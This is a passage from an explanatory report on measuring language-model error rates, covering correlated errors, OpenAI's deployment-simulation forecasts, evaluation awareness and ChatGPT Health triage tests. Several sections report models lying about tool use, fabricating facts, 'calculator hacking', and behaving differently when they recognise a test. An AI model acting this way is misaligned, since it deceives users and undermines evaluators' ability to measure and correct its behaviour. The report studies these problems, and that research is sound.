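*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) seems to point the other way. Reasoning in Qwen3 can be turned on or off without changing the model's parameters, so comparing the two modes isolates the effect of reasoning. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 in both modes, along with four other models, on 1,171 problems eight times each, for a total of 74,944 samples.

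The main measurement was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If *n* of the eight answers are wrong, and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, that chance is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, suppose three wrong answers recommend six grams and a fourth recommends eight. If two of the four are picked at random, the chance that they match is $(3 \times 2)/(4 \times 3)$, or one half.

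Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (five tests and two model sizes), typically by about 13 percentage points. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the match rate rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so the two modes were wrong on different sets of problems. When Althoubi compared only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

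Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning goes with more random errors, while Althoubi found that reasoning makes errors more alike. Both can be true, because Hägele and colleagues count right answers as part of the variation and Althoubi looks only at the wrong ones. A model that switches between the right answer and one particular mistake will have a high variance share, even though its wrong answers are identical.

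Suppose a frail patient should take no more than two grams of paracetamol a day, and reasoning changes the model's answers as in this invented example:

| Reasoning | "2" (right) | "4" | "3" | "8" | Variance share of squared error | Chance that two wrong answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 45% | 38% |
| On | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Both measures rise, and the model also becomes much more accurate.

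Althoubi compares reasoning with no reasoning, whereas Hägele and colleagues mainly compare long reasoning with short. When Hägele's team let the models reason for longer, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a sign that something has gone wrong, rather than the cause of the scatter.

In Althoubi's data, a vote of eight corrected about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, both for models with reasoning and for those without. Reasoning made the errors more alike, which should make voting less useful. For example, if a model is right on 40% of tries and its errors are split evenly among three wrong answers, the right answer wins a large vote, but if the errors all go to one wrong answer, that answer wins with 60%. Reasoning also cut the share of problems that Qwen3 mostly got wrong from 37% to 14%, which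 roughly offset the effect of the more similar errors.

### When a model keeps giving the same answer

In the invented example, a cautious user might ask twice and trust the dose if the answers match. With reasoning on, matching answers are right 69% of the time, compared with 60% for a single answer. With reasoning off, they are right only 14% of the time, compared with 20%, because the wrong answer "4" is the most likely to come up twice. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence the more often the model repeats the same mistake.

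Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat every time. They asked short factual questions and called an error self-consistent if the model's top-scoring answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all meant the same thing. (By the exact formula behind the $3/n$ rule, 15 matching answers are still compatible with a chance of up to 18% that the next answer would differ.) They compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from try to try, but their self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. This fits the finding that larger models' errors on easy questions are less random.

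Software that detects errors by looking for disagreement among a model's answers can miss self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time. Tan and colleagues tested one such method, which should give wrong answers a higher suspicion score than right ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of science questions, it ranked a wrong answer above a right one 88% of the time when the errors varied, but 46% of the time when they were self-consistent, which is slightly worse than chance.

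On harder questions, agreement among a model's repeated answers can be a poor sign that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, with 50 tries per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly below GPT-4.1's overall error rate of 52%. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when participants had it reason step by step. It was wrong 28% of the time when its answers agreed, compared with 42% overall.

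These results come from old models answering very hard questions, a few of which seem to have a wrong official answer, so the high error rates won't carry over to a routine question about paracetamol. But some of the mistakes were systematic. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave every participant who tried the question a wrong answer with strong agreement, even though the participants had written their own prompts.

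Having the model check its own answer is another way to ask again. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. Models whose judgments were more consistent with their own work also tended to reproduce more physician-confirmed medical mistakes. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes the mistakes, but the result is a reason not to be reassured when a model approves its own answer.

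Disagreement between answers is easier to interpret than agreement. If the model gives four grams on one try and two on the next in response to the same question, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. Asking twice is therefore useful, even though matching answers are only weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Asking in different words

People who ask again often change the wording, which can affect the answer more than repeating the same question. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, and compared how well agents did on the paraphrases and on the original wording. The effect varied substantially between models, and the newest ones were generally only modestly better. Oddly, a harmless paraphrase could make some agents fail, even though most coped well when the researchers made a tool fail or changed its data format. For harmful requests, as described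 earlier, rewording could change the probability of a bad answer by several orders of magnitude.

Even the order of the options in a multiple-choice question can affect a model's answer. Ding gave GPT-4.1 48 GPQA questions with the options in three different orders, and ran each version 50 times. The majority answer was the same in all three orders for only 56% of the questions, and for GPT-4.1 mini the figure was 35%. Someone who tested only one order could have mistaken a bias toward an option's position for a consistent answer based on its content.

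An error can therefore be systematic for one user and look random to the provider. Suppose a model always gives the wrong limit for "how many panadol can i take" but the right one for "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol?" Someone who types the first question every time will always get the wrong answer. The provider sees both wordings, and to them the model seems to be right on some occasions and wrong on others. (Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples in their multiple-choice prompts, so their variance includes some of this effect.)

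Rewording a question is therefore a better check than regenerating the answer, because it can avoid an error tied to the original phrasing. It won't help if the model gives the wrong dose for liver disease however the question is worded. Someone who hopes to hear that two more tablets are fine may also be tempted to keep rewording until the model gives that answer, much as a tester might keep extending a test until the model passes.

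The rest of the prompt can also link errors on different questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together when it takes a test repeatedly. Ali detected no such groups when answers were drawn independently, but they appeared when all the questions in a pass through the test shared worked examples or a random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. A tester who puts the same examples before each of 1,000 questions may therefore not have 1,000 independent tests.

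### Asking a different model

A second model might not share the first one's mistakes. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that both are wrong:

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two models' errors. If each is wrong 2% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.04% of questions. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for the written answers of open models, it is 0.53%.

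At that correlation, an answer that the second model confirms has about a 0.55% chance of being wrong, instead of 2%. If the models' errors were independent, the chance would be 0.04%. The second model would disagree with about three-quarters of the first one's mistakes, but also with an equal number of its correct answers, so when the models disagreed, the user would still have to find out which answer to believe.

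The correlation may well be higher among the strongest models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because a good examiner writes one wrong option that is more tempting than the others, but tempting wrong answers also exist outside examinations.

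*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even stronger correlation between models' errors in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from a different study, and because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

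Tan and colleagues give a more hopeful figure. Of the mistakes that Qwen2.5-14B always repeated, the much larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6%. This is compatible with the 60% because Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Llama may have answered many of these questions correctly. The questions were also open-ended, which leaves more ways to be wrong than three options do. A better model can thus correct many of the mistakes that a weaker one always repeats, though somebody who already uses one of the best models has less to gain.

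Picking a second model from another company may help less than picking an accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge from a model's internal numbers whether a claim was true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates also mattered, and these varied widely between pairs.

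Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. A user could similarly ask whether six grams is within the daily limit and, in a separate conversation, whether it is over. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

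Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. The nine models in Kohli's study came from seven families, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The formula used earlier to discount repeated tries of one prompt gives their value in independent votes:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

By the same formula, a second model raises the count from 1 to 1.4, and the next seven together add less than one more vote. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous, which probably accounts for part of the shortfall.

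A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer was often outvoted.

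Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often the whole group fails together. If three models are each wrong on half the questions and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly. On 330 problems from MATH-500, all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs had predicted about 2%. With only 17 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On those 17 problems, a user with a perfect method for choosing among the 67 models' answers would still get a wrong one.

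## Whether test conditions resemble real use

A model's failure rate is measured on one mix of prompts, and that mix can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 questions about paracetamol at random in August. One question in 1,000 mentions a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol, and the model fails on 20% of these because it leaves the remedy's paracetamol out of the daily total. It fails on 0.1% of all other questions. By January, colds are much more common, and the share of questions that mention such a remedy has risen to 20 in 1,000.

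| | August | January |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on ordinary questions | 99.9% × 0.1% = 0.10% | 98% × 0.1% = 0.10% |
| Failures on cold-remedy questions | 0.1% × 20% = 0.02% | 2% × 20% = 0.40% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.12% | 0.50% |

The failure rate has quadrupled, although the model has not changed. The August test would most likely have found three failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.26%. That bound was correct in August, but the January rate is nearly twice that bound. The test also gave little warning of the increase, since only about three of its 3,000 questions mentioned a cold remedy.

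In general, if prompts of kind *k* make up a share $w_k$ of the total and the model fails on a fraction $p_k$ of them, the overall failure rate is

$$\sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

A tester who knows every $p_k$ can work out the failure rate for any new mix. Measuring $p_k$ for a rare kind requires a separate sample, but it need not be huge. For example, 300 questions about cold remedies would produce about 60 failures, enough to estimate the rate as between roughly 16% and 25%.

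This only works for kinds of prompts that the tester has thought of. For other kinds, the tester can put a crude limit on how much they raise the failure rate. If 2% of prompts are of a new kind, they can raise it by at most two percentage points, even if the model fails on all of them. That may reassure someone who can tolerate a failure rate of 5%, but it doesn't help someone who needs a rate below 0.1%.

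### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has users can take its test prompts from them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this to forecast the behaviour of a model it has not yet released:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
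2. Remove the old model's reply and have the new model write one in its place.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grader count how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates with the forecast.

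The last step is unusual. Most tests of language models never face a check against what happened to users afterwards.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about having used a tool. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

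### How good the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI already judged this with Challenging Prompts, a test made of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour. It covers only disallowed content, such as hate or violence. Among behaviours of that type whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). For changes of that size across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

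The gap between 92% and 54% slightly overstates the difference between the two methods. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed, so the test indicated no direction of change. Including smaller changes, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Over 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

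That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the rates that Williams and colleagues published give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat this "no change" forecast. It did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test did not support the prediction (*p* = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before the release which behaviours will change that much.

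Five of the 20 behaviours show how mixed the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use ("no change") | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation forecast the rate of lying about tools very accurately, and the old rate alone could not have produced that forecast. But the two behaviours that matter most for advice are probably concealing uncertainty and fabricating facts, and predicting no change would have been more accurate than the simulation for both. The simulation predicted that fabrication would fall by half, but it rose by a fifth.

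These two behaviours cover only part of what can go wrong with advice. The grader counts a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that it is false. None of the 20 categories covers an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong dose that the model's reasoning presents as correct. OpenAI describes the method as general, so a developer could also use it to forecast wrong doses, but would need a grader that can detect them.

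The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This was about 21 times as common as forecast. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in conversations from its own release, so that a change in what people asked could not explain any remaining gap between simulated and real rates. Most of the large errors remained, including this one, so the main cause was a mismatch between the simulation and the live service. The researchers suspect the mismatch arose because they generated replies with different software from the kind that serves the public, and they have since addressed this.

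The change in users' prompts mattered less than one might expect. Without the mismatch, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for anyone who tests models on earlier prompts. But the result comes from one pair of successive ChatGPT models, and the researchers warn that it may not hold when a model gains major new abilities that change what people use it for.

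### What the simulation can't see

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion answers a day, a failure just below that rate would still happen almost 5,000 times a day. Finding rarer failures would take a larger sample or one of the methods for extrapolating beyond a test.

Misbehaviour that nobody has listed in advance has to be more common to be detected, occurring in about one in 35,000 replies. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. Misbehaviour at that rate should appear 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000 replies, and has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search found nothing new in GPT-5.4. When the researchers applied it retrospectively to simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, it detected calculator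 hacking, which first appeared with that model, but this is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour.

The sample also leaves out a lot of traffic. It excludes people who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, Temporary Chats, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's employees, the coding tool Codex, every conversation with an attached file, and the API, through which other companies build products on the model. So it would miss a hospital's own assistant, a photograph of a medicine label, and a lease in a PDF. People probably also use Temporary Chats for the medical and legal questions that embarrass them most.

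Finally, the new model writes only one reply, in a conversation that an older model helped to shape. If the new model would have asked about alcohol three turns earlier, the simulation can't show how the conversation would have gone from there. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Tools cause a further problem. A new reply may depend on a search or database lookup that the old model never made, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this method on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They then had a third model judge which sessions were real. When the second model had no extra information, the third mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This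 rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. OpenAI now uses such simulations before releases. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

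### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers don't have the private conversations, and they can't make the "no change" forecast because only the company knows how often its last model misbehaved. They can use public data such as WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish what they and the models wrote.

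Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the graders rely on the model's private reasoning, which an outside tester usually can't read. Without that reasoning, the average error for deceptive behaviour and similar categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance.

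An outsider can therefore use conversations that are two or three years old to estimate failure rates to within a factor of about three, which is enough to tell one failure in 100 from one in 10,000. But WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, and nobody has shown that it works as well for Claude or Gemini, or for a specialised assistant used only by nurses.

### Models that recognise a test

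Apart from any differences in medical content, test prompts often look like tests, unlike real ones. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If this changes how the model responds, the test measures behaviour that users never see.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. It showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025), which used different transcripts, found overall scores of up to 0.83.

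Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones as tests and 5.1% of simulated ones. For traditional tests the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, whether the test was public or private and whether it measured ability or good behaviour. The giveaways were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. (Some of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people who were trying out the model or doing their homework.)

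The researchers also checked how often the model mentioned being tested in its written reasoning. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in behavioural tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. They counted any reasoning about oversight separately, and found it in 62% to 76% of the behavioural tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

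This was a favourable case for the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation appears depends partly on which model wrote the replies, even after another model rewrites the last nine messages. Conversations with Claude models seemed more real to every model they tried.

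### Whether recognition changes the answers

If a model recognises that it is being tested, that doesn't weaken the evidence as long as it would have given the same answer anyway. Findings differ on how often recognising a test changes the answer.

Some studies found clear effects. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) located internal signals that accompany test awareness in open models, then strengthened or weakened them. This changed the models' behaviour on safety tasks, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing signals associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more.

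*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open models, or deleted them, and found at most a small effect on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) offers one explanation for the conflict with larger effects found elsewhere. It cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model may be good at recognising tests but rarely act on what it recognises.

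A model's behavior may also depend on what the test seems to be for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it described the request as a test of its abilities than when it described it as a test of its limits. A single measure of test awareness would combine these two cases.

Deleting the remarks is an imperfect experiment, since a model can act on a clue it never mentions. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style in tests than in use. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from the reasoning, the difference in style was still 7% in their main model and 65% in a smaller one.

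Testers of the strongest models have become cautious about their own results. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt it into blackmail and worse, because the model often recognised the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic wrote that its later model Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness that was "not always verbalized". Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way, according to the newsletter Transformer.

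Nearly all of this research concerns harmful requests and deceptive behaviour, but ordinary advice, such as a recommended dose of paracetamol, could also differ between tests and real use. Even if a model has no obvious reason to answer differently in a test, a prompt that reads like an examination question may make a textbook answer more likely than "had 6 panadol since breakfast" does. In that sense, evaluation awareness is one more difference between the test's prompts and the users'.

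Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of the prompts it would classify as a test and on 0.1% of those it would classify as real. Suppose also that it would classify 99% of the test's prompts and 5% of users' prompts as a test, which is close to the figures for GPT-5.2. The failure rate will then be about 0.011% in the test and 0.096% for users. Adding more test prompts of the same kind would only make the 0.011% estimate more precise.

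### When the model changes

Every failure rate in a report was measured on a particular version of a model, with particular instructions and tools. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within eleven weeks it had published three more documents: *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), about an update to two models that were only weeks old; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about GPT-6.1 Terra; and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The first two list new rounds of tests on health and invented facts, so OpenAI evidently did not assume that the old results still held.

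A hospital or a law firm would find it hard to keep up with those updates. A pharmacist working 40 hours a week would take twelve and a half weeks to do the 500 hours of grading needed to support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and all of the updates would have come out by then.

Old test results are still useful for estimating a newer model's failure rates. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 9 of the 20 rates that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and none changed by a factor of more than about six, so the old rates gave the right order of magnitude for nearly all of them. The direction of change is much harder to predict. The rate of hateful content more than tripled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, halved with GPT-5.2 and doubled again with GPT-5.4, so a newer model is not necessarily safer on any particular measure. If these figures are typical, a tester who needs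 the next version to stay below one failure in 1,000 would want the present version's failure rate to be several times lower than that limit.

Changes around the model can matter as much as a new model. The same model, GPT-5.4, behaved very differently in the simulation and in the live service when it came to calculator hacking. Rates also drift between releases. For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. They can't say how much of this variation came from users and how much from OpenAI, which adjusted the model's hidden instructions and other settings during that time.

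The practical answer is to repeat the test after every change, so the test must be inexpensive to run. Nubank, a digital bank with about 140 million customers, tests its support assistant with simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models play the customers and react to what the assistant writes, while software makes up the results of the assistant's tools. A new version of the assistant can therefore change the course of the conversation, which it could not do if the test replayed an old one.

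One study compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions of a bank's assistant that handles card deliveries. The versions differed in their underlying model, instructions or tools. Average failure scores in the simulation correlated strongly with those in real use, though the correlation is based on only four versions. The bank uses the simulation to decide which changes to try with real customers, and relies on those trials to measure small differences. This is sensible for delivery questions, where a bad answer wastes some of a customer's time, but a trial of an assistant that gives advice on medicine doses could injure someone.

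If a provider changes a model without announcing it, testers won't know when to retest. A hospital could guard against this by sending the model the same 300 questions every week and having a pharmacist check any answer in which the recommended dose has changed. This would reveal a large change in the model quickly. But even if all 300 answers were right, the $3/n$ rule would only put the failure rate for questions of that kind below 1%.

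## What tests of medical and legal advice have found

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai began testing how well it handled triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that it underestimated the urgency in 52% of its responses to emergencies. Those emergencies involved only two illnesses, and one of them accounted for most of the underestimates.

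The team wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They sent each of the 60 descriptions to ChatGPT Health 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. It had to assign each of the 960 messages one of four levels of urgency. For half of the descriptions, three doctors had used clinical guidelines to agree on a single right answer.

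| Right answer | Descriptions | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

When ChatGPT Health erred about patients who could stay at home, it was always too cautious. It usually recommended an ordinary appointment and never sent a patient to the emergency department. Much of this caution seems reasonable. ChatGPT Health told a man with a sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 responses when it had only his symptoms, and in none when the message included a negative strep test.

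The emergencies were an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. The team later added four textbook emergencies. The study's supplement gives the number of responses that recommended too little urgency:

| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
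| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The asthma errors look systematic, since they recurred in nearly every version of the message and ChatGPT Health gave similar explanations each time. Those explanations mentioned the warning signs but discounted them because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The ketoacidosis errors may be random, or they may depend on details that varied between the messages. Sending each version several times would have helped show which.

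A reviewer in the journal's published *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that the model had not really been tested 960 times, because most of the variations hardly affected its answers, and the researchers agreed. Among the 12 descriptions of emergencies, two responses to the same description have a correlation of about 0.75. By the formula for repeated tries, the 192 responses therefore provide about as much information as 16 independent ones.

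The failure rate also depends on which emergencies the test includes. It is 52% for the original two and 17% for all six, and neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health fails in the emergencies people ask about. The perfect record on textbook emergencies is encouraging, but it covers only four illnesses. Even if the team had drawn those four at random from all textbook emergencies, the upper bound on the share that ChatGPT Health mishandles would be 53%.

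One variation, a reassuring remark from friends or family, did affect the responses. In the 30 descriptions where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, it raised the share of responses that differed from the usual recommendation from 3% to 13%. Nearly all of the changed recommendations were still acceptable.

The test also found a failure in a separate safety feature, a banner with a crisis line number. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood test results. The team tried seven such scenarios in two versions each. Of these 14 messages, ten never triggered the banner, two always did, and two did only some of the time. Sending one of those ten messages again would probably not have brought up the banner.

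### A letter or a paragraph

OpenAI objected to the test. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. (It opened to users across the United States in July, as OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced.)

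The objection has some merit, because the test's prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much these instructions affected the results.

They began with 17 scenarios of their own. In an asthma case, when the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 tries and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Both recommended it all 25 times when they answered in their own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

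The researchers then gave the 60 original descriptions to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original wording and a rewrite in the style of a patient, and asked for either a letter or free text. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also converted the free text into letters. For the four descriptions of asthma and ketoacidosis, the share of answers below the emergency level was:

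| Wording of the message | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's style | 21% | 50% |

This time, free text made the models look worse. In an early version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded from the first experiment that natural conversation corrects triage failures, but they withdrew that claim. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) likewise found that a multiple-choice format helped two small open models and hurt a third.

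Most of the free-text "failures" were milder than the word suggests. In all of them, the models recommended seeing a doctor within the next day or two, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, they typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The graders had to choose one letter for this advice, and they chose the one for 24–48 hours. A doctor who reviewed two of the answers about these emergencies considered them safe. But the models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the grading.

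Across all 60 descriptions, the recommendation in 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. A test that stops after one message can't show what happens next, so it can't confirm OpenAI's suggestion that follow-up questions would have prevented the errors.

The asthma attack without test results was the hardest case in every format. With the original prompt, the six models underestimated its urgency in 8 of 12 answers, and they did so in every free-text answer to the patient-style version. But the reviewing doctor didn't think either asthma case had to be an emergency, so these answers may not show a systematic error that the models share. The reviewer's opinion doesn't settle the matter, because the original study's doctors had relied on asthma guidelines. If the reviewer is right, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 failures weren't failures, and its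 failure rate on these emergencies falls from 52% to 8%.

### Triage by other models

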